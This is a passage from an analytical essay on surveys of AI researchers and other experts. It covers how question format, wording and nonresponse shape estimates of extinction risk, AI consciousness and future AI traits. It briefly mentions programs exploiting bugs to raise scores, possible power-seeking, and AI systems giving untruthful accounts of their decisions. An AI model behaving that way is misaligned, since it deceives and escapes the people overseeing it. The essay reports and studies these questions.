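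A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for being struck by lightning. Another would see ordinary events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a given number on a die. If the examples account for most of the difference, the first group should give tiny estimates and the second should not.

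Research on how people read probabilities suggests that the format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide for statisticians, people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) note earlier findings that "1 in 200" also feels more likely than "5 in 1000". If odds make a given risk feel larger, a person with the same level of worry will choose a smaller risk when answering in odds than in percentages. This would help explain why estimates given in odds are lower, but such differences in perception seem unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

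Neither format is clearly better. The same guide recommends frequencies over percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, which favours the odds. But it also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the ten examples required. A question with a fixed denominator, such as "how many chances in 10 million?", would avoid both problems.

The low answers also look too low. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs strike roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one between 2023 and 2100 is about 1 in 1.3 million. If such an impact had a 1 in 12 chance of causing human extinction, it would account for the entire 1 in 15 million, leaving nothing for nuclear war, pandemics or AI. The graduates probably had no stable belief about extinction and made up numbers in a way that depended on the format, so it would be a mistake to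 treat the odds as what they really thought.

### How far the effect carries over to AI researchers

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with AI researchers. The effect may be smaller among them, because they work with probabilities and many have met the question before. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's experts less because most already had views, and its superforecasters less because they were more fluent with probabilities. The sample of the public also did poorly on short-range questions with known answers, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is like scoring at the 3rd percentile of a group.

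Training is only a partial defence, however. People tend to overestimate small probabilities, and in one line of experiments professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology did so, as did students. AI researchers may be less affected by format than the graduates and still be affected a lot, because the graduates' answers shifted by nearly six orders of magnitude. Suppose changing the format moved researchers a third as far, measured in orders of magnitude. Their 5% would become about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,800. Even if it moved them only a tenth as far, their estimate would fall by almost three quarters, to about 1.3%.

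AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that respondents who answered 5% meant roughly 5%. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would pick 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant tiny numbers. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has appeared only once, and even if it is real, the lower answers might not be more reliable.

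The point about whole numbers addresses rounding, but people can anchor on the range from 1 to 99 without rounding. Someone who feels that extinction is a remote possibility may write 5% because weather forecasts use numbers like that for remote possibilities. The point about high answers is stronger. On every version of the question, at least two in five respondents gave 10% or more, and it is difficult to read those answers as "one in a million". The doubtful answers are those between about 1% and 5%, which roughly a quarter of the sample gave. If all of those respondents meant something tiny, the median would fall sharply but the share who see a risk of 10% or more would not change, which makes that share a more reliable statistic than the median.

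AI Impacts also argues that if examples of rare events lowered estimates, people who had thought at length about AI risk should already have come across such comparisons and lowered theirs. But on the extinction questions, the median was higher among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject (9%) than among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" (5%).

A second piece of evidence for this argument contains what looks like an error. Grace and colleagues print a table in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives the more thoughtful group a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The 71% also fits badly with the 38% for all respondents. Two cells were probably swapped, and the 71%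 belongs to extremely good outcomes while the 41% printed there belongs to extremely bad ones. The corrected figures are consistent with both the median and the 38%, but the difference between the groups shrinks to 41% against 34%.

People who have thought more still show a modest tendency to give higher numbers, but Grace and colleagues say this is hard to interpret, because worry may be what made those people think. Reading more about AI risk could also anchor researchers more firmly to the range from 1 to 99, because the estimates they encounter are nearly always percentages. The comparison counts against the idea that reflection by itself leads people to one in a million. It can't show what they would write if asked for odds, because both groups answered in percentages.

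The same limit applies to AI Impacts' statement that the 5% is robust across question variants. The medians stayed between 5% and 10% across variants that changed the cause, the deadline and the layout, but no variant changed the unit.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critique of one of the LEAP panel's questions, cites the 750,000-fold gap as proof that presentation can bias answers enormously. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the gap reflects a problem with measuring very low probabilities, which is separate from framing effects in general. The distinction is fair, and the measurement problem doesn't affect most LEAP forecasts, because they concern events of middling probability. It would distort estimates of extinction risk the most. The same author said that the panel was running its own tests of framing, with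 results to come, and these may provide new evidence.

### What researchers name when nobody suggests extinction

A survey from University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to describe their worries in their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report 4,260 usable responses from the summer of 2024. Of those, 3,718 included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

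| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this result should correct the emphasis on speculative dangers in media and policy. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose problems come from how it is used.

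The ranking depends partly on how the team defined the categories. An answer such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" went under existential risk, while worries about whether AI shares human interests went under alignment and control. If no answer carried both labels, merging the two categories would give 7.4% and move the topic to fourth place, just ahead of jobs. Merging misuse with malicious use would widen the lead at the top. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment. She also writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

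A figure of 3.4% is compatible with a 5% median because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from misinformation at 95%. All 100 might well name misinformation if asked what worries them most. In that case, the UCL survey would report that 0% named existential risk, and ESPAI would report a median of 5%.

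ESPAI's own results make this plausible. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. So many of the respondents behind the 5% median also worry about the problems that top the UCL list. The general mood was also similar in the two surveys. Only 9% of UCL respondents thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, and 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

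The UCL result refutes the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But it provides little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because the question's wording ("one thing" and "most") excludes any risk a respondent ranks second. Answers also varied with opinions about the technology. Among those who agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

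O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating its respondents as experts who can predict, and argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' views are. Grace and colleagues largely concede the first point. The second is less convincing, because ESPAI's published answers range from zero to near certainty, and readers can easily see that disagreement unless they are given only the median.

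### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that the questions presuppose the danger. A researcher who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy has no natural way to say so, because the form accepts only a number, and any number above zero can end up in a headline about risk.

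The objection applies to some questions more than others. Respondents to the question with five outcomes must assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes. The control question refers to "human inability to control" AI as if it were a fact, which may partly explain its high answers. The general question assumes less because it refers only to "future AI advances", and a respondent who sees no danger can enter 0%.

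AI Impacts replies that the survey does not dwell on extinction. Half of the respondents got the questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example, and the three extinction questions appear near the end. The five-outcome question gives equal space to good and bad results. If many people had found the subject absurd, some should have quit when they reached it, but about 95% of those who answered anything got to the final page.

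This answers the objection that the survey as a whole pushes people towards alarm. It is a weaker answer for individual questions, because people can finish a survey and still be influenced by what it asks. Someone who had never considered extinction may infer from the question that serious people do, and write 2% where she would otherwise have said nothing. The random order of topics allows a partial check. If order matters, the half who rated everyday risks first should give different extinction estimates from the other half.

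AI Impacts also defends asking for guesses at all. It argues that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology rests on someone's guess about its dangers, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. On that view, a loaded question should be reworded. Addressing Dietterich's objection would then take at least one more version of the question, which first asks whether respondents think AI could cause human extinction and requests a number only from those who say yes.

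## Surveys on consciousness and other properties of AI systems

Forecasts of human-level AI will eventually turn out right or wrong, even if it takes decades, but researchers may never learn whether a forecast of when AI systems will be conscious was correct. A chatbot can write that it is in pain whether or not it has feelings, and researchers have no agreed test to tell which is the case.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of two groups. The first was 582 AI researchers, 6.2% of those invited from the list of authors that ESPAI had used in 2023. The second was a sample of 825 US adults that matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. In the survey, subjective experience meant having a first-person view of the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. If an AI system has it,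 there is something it is like to be that system.

As in ESPAI, a random half of each group gave probabilities for fixed dates, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities.

| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
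| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

In ESPAI, the fixed-years form makes the 50% date for human-level AI many years later. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, it hardly moved the 50% date for conscious AI but changed the probabilities for earlier and later years. When they fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, the average probability for 2050 was 49% in the fixed-years form and 52% in the other. For 2100 it was 66% against 77%, the same direction as in ESPAI. For 2025 the order reversed, with 18% against 4%. The form therefore strongly affects how likely researchers seem to think it is that AI is already conscious.

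One cause may be that the fixed-probabilities form did not let respondents answer "never". All respondents separately gave the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, and at least a quarter of the researchers put it at 50% or more. These researchers don't think the chance of an AI system having subjective experience will reach 90% by any year, but the form required them to name one. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this made the form's dates too early and less reliable.

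Respondents also answered an easier question near the start of the survey, choosing the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have subjective experience. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". Among the researchers, 59% chose 2024 or 2034. Most of them should therefore have put the chance by 2034 above 50%, but the median in the fixed-date form was only 25%. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the lack of options between 2034 and 2100, since someone who expected 2050 had to pick a date that was too early or too late. The early question also used a shorter definition of subjective experience.

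Researchers were more sceptical about suffering. At the end of the survey, some of them estimated the chance that AI systems able to feel pain and suffering would exist by 2100, and the median was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues take this as a sign that answers depend on which aspects of experience the wording emphasises. That may be right, but the two answers are also consistent. A system could see colours without being able to suffer, so suffering should be the less likely of the two. (The extinction questions in ESPAI went wrong in the opposite way, when a part came out more likely than the whole.)

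It is also unclear whether respondents all meant the same thing by "consciousness". Before they saw the full definition, they were asked which capacities consciousness requires. Only 53% of the researchers who got this question included subjective experience, which many philosophers equate with consciousness, while 79% included self-awareness. Some respondents may have kept using their own meaning after reading the definition.

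### A panel of people who have thought about it

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) looked for people who already knew the subject. They recruited through research groups, academic networks, AI policy organisations and professional contacts, and by writing to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. In February and March 2025, 67 people took part. Caviola and Saad asked them for reasons as well as numbers, and the survey took a median of 68 minutes.

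In this survey, a "digital mind" is a computer system capable of subjective experience, including a simulated brain. Participants had to exclude systems with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one. The median probability that one would exist was 4.5% for 2025, 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

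Caviola and Saad call these figures remarkably similar to those of the AI researchers, but warn that the two surveys asked about different things. The similarity is weaker support than it looks, because the US public, most of whom have studied neither neural networks nor the philosophy of mind, also gave 2050 as its 50% date. Three groups with such different knowledge may agree because the evidence is plain to everyone, but it is at least as likely that expertise makes little difference to the answer and that 2050 is a round number for "some decades from now".

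The panel's overall figure also combines very different estimates from its subgroups. For 2040, the median was about 50% among the 18 specialists in digital minds and 15% among the seven professional forecasters, so a panel with more forecasters would probably have produced a lower overall figure. Most participants also had some connection to communities that take the possibility of digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Caviola and Saad say they cannot tell whether people join these communities because they already care about digital minds, pick up the belief there, or come to it by studying the arguments.

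### What predicting one's peers can test

Both surveys included a question with a known answer. Caviola and Saad asked participants to predict their own expert group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040, and based pay partly on accuracy.

| Group | People | Group's actual median | Average prediction of that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
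| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophy, cognitive and social science | 20 | 35% | 33.2% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30.4% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

Caviola and Saad describe the philosophers and scientists as remarkably accurate, but four of the five groups predicted almost the same number, between 30% and 33%. The philosophers may have been accurate only because their group's median happened to be near this common guess. The forecasters guessed nearly the same number and missed by 15 points.

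The results from Dreksler and colleagues raise a similar doubt. In the fixed-date form, the researchers' median guess at their colleagues' answer for 2034 was 50%, twice the true figure of 25%. In the other form, their median guess at the year by which their colleagues would give a 50% chance was 2050, exactly right. The researchers were randomly assigned a form, so one half can't have known their colleagues' views much better than the other. People who have no idea often write 50%, and may well write 2050 when asked for a date this century.

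The scoring compares a person's guess with what colleagues wrote, so even a perfect score would show only that the person knows the group, not whether they are right about the subject. An astronomer in 1500, for example, could have predicted very accurately that other astronomers believed the Sun went round the Earth. Caviola and Saad similarly note that a good score in their own survey may reflect skill at inferring who else took part.

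Peer prediction still has uses. It can show that people misjudge opinion in their own field, as the AI policy experts seem to have done when they underestimated their group by 18 points. This matters if they keep quiet because they think their view is unusual. If good predictors consistently held different views from bad ones, that might also be evidence about the subject itself. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 such correlations and found four significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. None survived a correction for the number of tests. The strongest linked better prediction to faster expected growth in the population of digital minds, but it is far too weak to support a conclusion.

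### Traits that somebody can check

ESPAI also asks about the traits of future AI systems, mostly how they will behave. In 2023, about 650 respondents rated how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, 81.4% that they would talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69.1% that they would frequently surprise humans. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below "even chance".

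Some of these answers will be easy to check. Judges can read conversations with a system and with human experts without knowing which is which, and they can do this before 2043. Records of what a system did can show whether it reached a goal in an unexpected way. But that question sets a low bar, because a single leading system would be enough, and game-playing programs were already exploiting bugs to raise their scores years before the survey. Power-seeking is harder to check, because two observers could watch a system acquire computing resources and disagree about whether it was seeking power or just finishing its task.

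Whether an AI system truthfully explains its decisions is closer to the consciousness questions, because it concerns what happens inside the system. Only 20% of 912 respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. For 2043, the median answer was an "even chance" that at least some systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, confirming that it changes the system's answer, and checking whether the hint appears in its explanation. Such tests are incomplete, but everyone can agree on what counts as a failure.

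No comparable test exists for subjective experience. The researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance that people could tell if an AI system had it at 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that people couldn't tell even after it happened. A future theory of consciousness could in principle win general acceptance and settle old forecasts, but nobody can score them until then.

### Who is an expert on consciousness?

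AI researchers know how the systems work, neuroscientists know what happens in a brain when a person reports an experience, and philosophers know where the arguments fail, but none of them has ever confirmed that a machine was conscious. When Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers whose expertise matters for deciding whether a machine is conscious, 77% rated technical AI experts as very or extremely important. The figures were 75% for neuroscientists and psychologists, 58% for philosophers of mind, and 34% for the AI system's own statements.

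The specialists do not share a theory of consciousness. According to the book *AI and Consciousness*, one leading account, integrated information theory, implies that some current AI systems are at least slightly conscious. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that experience might need a biological body, in which case no computer will ever have it. Specialists cannot decide between these positions just by learning more about chips or neurons.

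Even if the experts agreed, their agreement would be weak evidence, because averaging their answers does not remove an error that the whole field shares. Weather forecasters can share an error too, but if it rains on half the days they said would be dry, they find out within weeks and adjust. A field that has never been corrected in this way can keep a large shared error indefinitely, and its members may agree because they read the same papers or talk to the same people.

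Progress in AI does not provide the missing feedback. In the 2024 survey, researchers who used generative AI more than once a day had a median 50% date of 2043, compared with 2050 for those who used it about once a week. The more frequent users may have noticed something relevant, or they may have been impressed by its fluent conversation. One consideration in Caviola and Saad's survey was that people used to expect digital minds to arrive before artificial general intelligence and now expect the reverse, perhaps because they raise the standard for consciousness each time a machine meets it.

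Deference can make agreement look stronger than it is. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds*, Caviola says that he is not an expert on consciousness and usually defers to the survey's medians, although his own estimates are slightly lower. This is sensible for a social scientist, but if many people do the same and then answer the next survey, its results will seem to confirm the earlier ones even though no one has learned anything new.

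### The case for asking anyway

The surveys are much better evidence about opinion. Dreksler and colleagues consider their own forecasts more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology. The surveys show how much researchers disagree. Among researchers asked about fixed dates, the middle half of estimates for 2100 ranged from 30% to 95%, so companies and governments have no consensus to plan around.

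Surveys also show which views are marginal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems are conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. A later survey, mainly about consciousness in infants, asked which groups have some conscious members. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 6% of respondents ticked current AI systems and 39% ticked future ones. Respondents had no "don't know" option, so a blank box could mean doubt or denial. Even so, it would be wrong to say that most experts believe today's systems are conscious, or that no serious person expects later ones to be.

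Such corrections matter because experts have some influence on public opinion. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 people imagined future AI systems that seemed fully human and, on average, rated them about as conscious as an ant. The ratings rose when experts said the system was conscious, but they stayed low.

Better questions could get more out of the same experts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes splitting the problem into how credible each theory of consciousness is and how well a system meets that theory's conditions. If the theories $T_1, T_2, \dots$ exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, then

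$$P(\text{conscious}) = \sum_i P(T_i)\times P(\text{conscious}\mid T_i).$$

Someone who assigns 40% probability to a theory on which a system has an even chance of being conscious, and 60% to one that rules out consciousness in computers, should put the overall probability that the system is conscious at 20%. A colleague who says 45% may agree about the system and disagree only about how likely each theory is. Readers couldn't tell this from the overall probabilities alone.

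*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) applies a similar idea by asking experts about specific indicators and calculating a probability for each theoretical stance. Its results for language models rest on few responses, six complete and ten partial. Evidence can correct an expert who is wrong about whether a system has a certain kind of memory, but it can't yet show how much that memory matters for consciousness.

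Caviola and Saad suggest adding short-term questions, such as whether the rights of digital minds will become a political issue within two years. The answers could be used to test the panel, as seed questions are in other fields. However, they would test political foresight, and someone with good political foresight may still be wrong about whether a machine feels anything.

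## Who is invited and who answers

Different groups of experts give very different estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The median AI researcher in ESPAI 2023 gave a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% on a similar question. A few months later, most of the national security professionals in another survey put the chance of extinction below 1%. Some of the difference comes from how the questions were worded, but much of it comes from who was invited.

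The safety leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* (Brandt and Segal) describes a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people, mostly academics in machine learning, for their opinions and tested their familiarity with AI safety.

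| Survey | Date | Invited and answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | October 2023 | 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 answered (15%) | Probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% |
| Field | Published January 2025 | 1,090 invited, 111 answered (10%) | Agreement that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
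| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 published answers, no response rate | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25% |
| CFR | 30 April–16 June 2026 | 362 answered, no response rate | "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" | 46% expected concentration, 54% diffusion |
| IST | 30 April–15 July 2026 | 350 invited, 111 answered (32%) | Probability of extinction caused by AI within 50 years, chosen from a list of ranges | Most chose less than 1% |

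Only ESPAI and the safety leaders' survey have nearly the same question, but the wording differs. ESPAI's question covers harm caused by AI, while the safety leaders' question covers any cause, including nuclear war. The safety leaders also understood "permanent human disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of a disempowerment that might not be bad. These differences probably raised the safety leaders' answers, but they are unlikely to explain all of the fivefold gap. The safety leaders' lowest answer, out of 59, was 5%, whereas about two in five ESPAI respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%.

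The IST question covers only literal extinction, with a shorter deadline and preset answer ranges, so its result may not be the opposite extreme it appears to be. The same respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years. Depending on which answer a writer cites, the survey could make national security professionals look relaxed or terrified.

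The two groups that answered in 2026 nearly agree on dates. The median safety leader gave 2033 as the year by which there is a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median IST respondent gave 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. ESPAI's much later dates come from 2023, so two and a half years of progress may explain the gap just as well as any difference between the groups.

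The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, clearly shows how the choice of respondents can change a result. Everyone answered the same question, but Brandt and Segal report that 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to control the most advanced AI in 2035, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. The oldest group made up 41% of those who gave their age. Without them, about 57% would have expected concentration, making it the majority view instead of the minority view. The questionnaire consists mainly of sliders, rankings and multiple-choice questions, and it can't be used to compare extinction estimates because no question covers the probability of a catastrophe.

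The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) recruited respondents for *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* by emailing its own members and a network of partner institutes. The headline uses the word "experts", but most respondents were experts in something other than AI. Of those who rated their familiarity with AI's technical side on a five-point scale, 27% chose one of the bottom two points.

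### The worst case for nonresponse

In ESPAI 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Nobody knows what the other 85% of the researchers invited would have answered. If all of them would have given less than 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. If all of them would have given 10% or more, it would be 91%. For a response rate $r$ and a share $p$ among those who answered, the share $q$ among everyone invited must satisfy

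$$rp \le q \le rp + (1-r).$$

This range is as wide as the share of people who did not answer, which is 85 percentage points for ESPAI and 96 for the University College London survey, with its 4% response rate. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. The usual margin of error for the 38% is less than two points either way, but it accounts only for chance in random sampling and is valid only if the people who answered are like those who didn't. When fewer than half of those invited answer, the median for the whole group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

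The truth is very unlikely to be at either end. It is more useful to ask how strongly opinion would have to affect participation to change the result. Suppose researchers who would give at least 10% were $k$ times as likely to answer as the others. Then

$$q = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}.$$

If people who see a risk of 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as others, their true share would be 23%, and if they were five times as likely, it would be 11%. If they were half as likely, it would be 55%. So even if worried people were much more likely to take part, a substantial minority would still see a risk of 10% or more.

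The 5% median is more sensitive to who answers. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and the median falls below 5% if that share drops below half. Suppose 17.3% of the invited researchers who would say 5% or more had answered, compared with 12.7% of the rest. Then exactly half of everyone invited would say 5% or more. Such a gap in response rates would be easy to miss, and any larger one would put the median for everyone invited below 5%.

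### What narrows the range

A 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be heavily biased, so the evidence about who took part matters more than the rate.

ESPAI's $50 payment probably made its respondents more representative, since money can attract people who don't care about the subject. Before the main survey, the organisers offered the payment to one pilot group and not to another. The group offered payment answered at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

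The invitation was also too vague for many people to have refused it because of the extinction questions. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If they all left because they found the idea absurd, adding them back would lower the share who gave at least a 10% chance from 38% to about 32%. The share who gave at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. This is a harsh assumption, since many of them probably left before the third page or got bored.

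Few people dropped out later, and AI Impacts worked out a worst case for them too. Even if the least worried 5% of respondents had left before the end, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%.

Some researchers might have recognised the organisers and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations had response rates of 8–9% before reminders, but AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also don't rule out a bias in who answered, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics. Comparing the answers under each logo would be a better test.

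For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Some groups were much less likely to take part.

| Group | Chance of answering, relative to the average | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Same median extinction risk as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
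| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Citations had no significant effect on dates for HLMI |
| People in Asia | 84% | HLMI 11 years earlier and a median extinction risk of 10%, among those who took their first degree in Asia |

Correcting for these differences would change little. Women made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Even if they were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give a 10% risk, weighting them properly would lower the 38% by less than one point. Weighting researchers from Asia properly would bring the dates forward and raise the risk estimates, so their low participation can't explain the survey's high risk figures.

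A more persuasive check comes from people who had barely thought about the subject. ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The example for the lowest option was "I can't remember thinking about this", and for the next it was a topic that had come up in conversation a few times. People who chose either option gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as for everyone. Probably few of them took the survey to promote a cause they had hardly considered. Campaigners may well have been keener to take part, but they did not produce the 5% median.

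Subtler kinds of bias remain. AI Impacts argues that the AI safety community can't be much more than a tenth of the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject. But people outside that community can also have opinions that make them more or less willing to answer. Grace and colleagues report that 1,113 respondents, about 40% of the sample, had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", and the survey describes "a lot" as enough to have one's own views.

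The checks also provide almost no direct evidence of what the people who refused think. In 2024, AI Impacts gave them a link to explain why they refused, but only 12 people used it. Two objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. If a tenth of all nonrespondents had refused for similar reasons and would all have given a risk below 10%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who answered, the 38% would fall only to 35%. But 12 replies are far too few to establish that a tenth is the right figure.

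AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If a large enough offer got 60% of a random group of a few hundred researchers to answer, the worst-case range for that group would shrink from 85 points to 40. The organisers could also compare people who answered the first invitation with people who answered only after the last reminder, who are probably more like those who never answered. For now, a very large bias looks unlikely, and the finding that a sizeable minority of AI authors see at least a 10% risk is more reliable than the exact median.

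### People who join a field because of what they believe

Beliefs can affect a survey well before anyone is invited or fails to respond, by influencing who enters the profession from which the invitees are chosen. Even if every guest at the summit had answered, the survey would have described people who had mostly decided years earlier that threats to humanity were worth devoting their careers to. The organisers acknowledge this in their note on the results.

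A made-up example shows how strongly self-selection can skew a field's views. Suppose 10,000 people study the arguments about AI risk, and 1,000 of them conclude that the chance of disaster is at least 25%. Then 20% of that group take jobs in AI safety, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The field has 290 members, and 200 of them (69%) believe the risk is at least 25%, compared with 10% of everyone who studied the arguments.

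The same process probably affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who doesn't expect it until the next century has less reason to work on its dangers now, so safety leaders are likely to be people who expect it soon. The process can also make other groups too optimistic. A researcher who becomes convinced that advanced AI would be disastrous may stop building it, and then no longer be among the authors ESPAI invites. People who think AI will never achieve much may choose another branch of computer science.

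The safety leaders may still be right. People who study volcanoes also tend to worry about them, and they know more about volcanoes than anyone else. But agreement among safety leaders is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among people who started with no view. The arguments that persuaded the safety leaders may be good, and a sceptic would do better to read those arguments than to count the people who accept them.

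There is no worst-case formula for this kind of selection, because nobody has a list of the people who considered entering a discipline and didn't. Researchers could ask students for their estimates before they specialise and follow them for several years. They could also give the arguments to people chosen at random. Field did a small version of this, randomly assigning participants different short passages about AI and asking for their opinions before and after. A few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of work, but random assignment ensures that participants did not choose the passages because they already agreed with them.

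Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people for the IST survey through professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. They warn that the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 85% of respondents worked on its risks and opportunities. The survey's 32% response rate is the highest of those known, but it means that about a third of a hand-picked group answered. ESPAI is a better basis for claims about a profession, even with a 15% response rate, because anyone could reconstruct its invitation list from published papers.

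### Is publishing AI papers the right expertise?

The presence of respondents who had barely thought about superhuman machines eases the worry about bias in who answered, but it makes the survey's evidence about risk weaker. There is little reason to give much weight to an answer from someone who can't remember considering the question. Publishing in a leading venue does not show that a researcher has studied how AI might cause a catastrophe or how governments would react.

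In Field's survey, respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety and several from ordinary machine learning. 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

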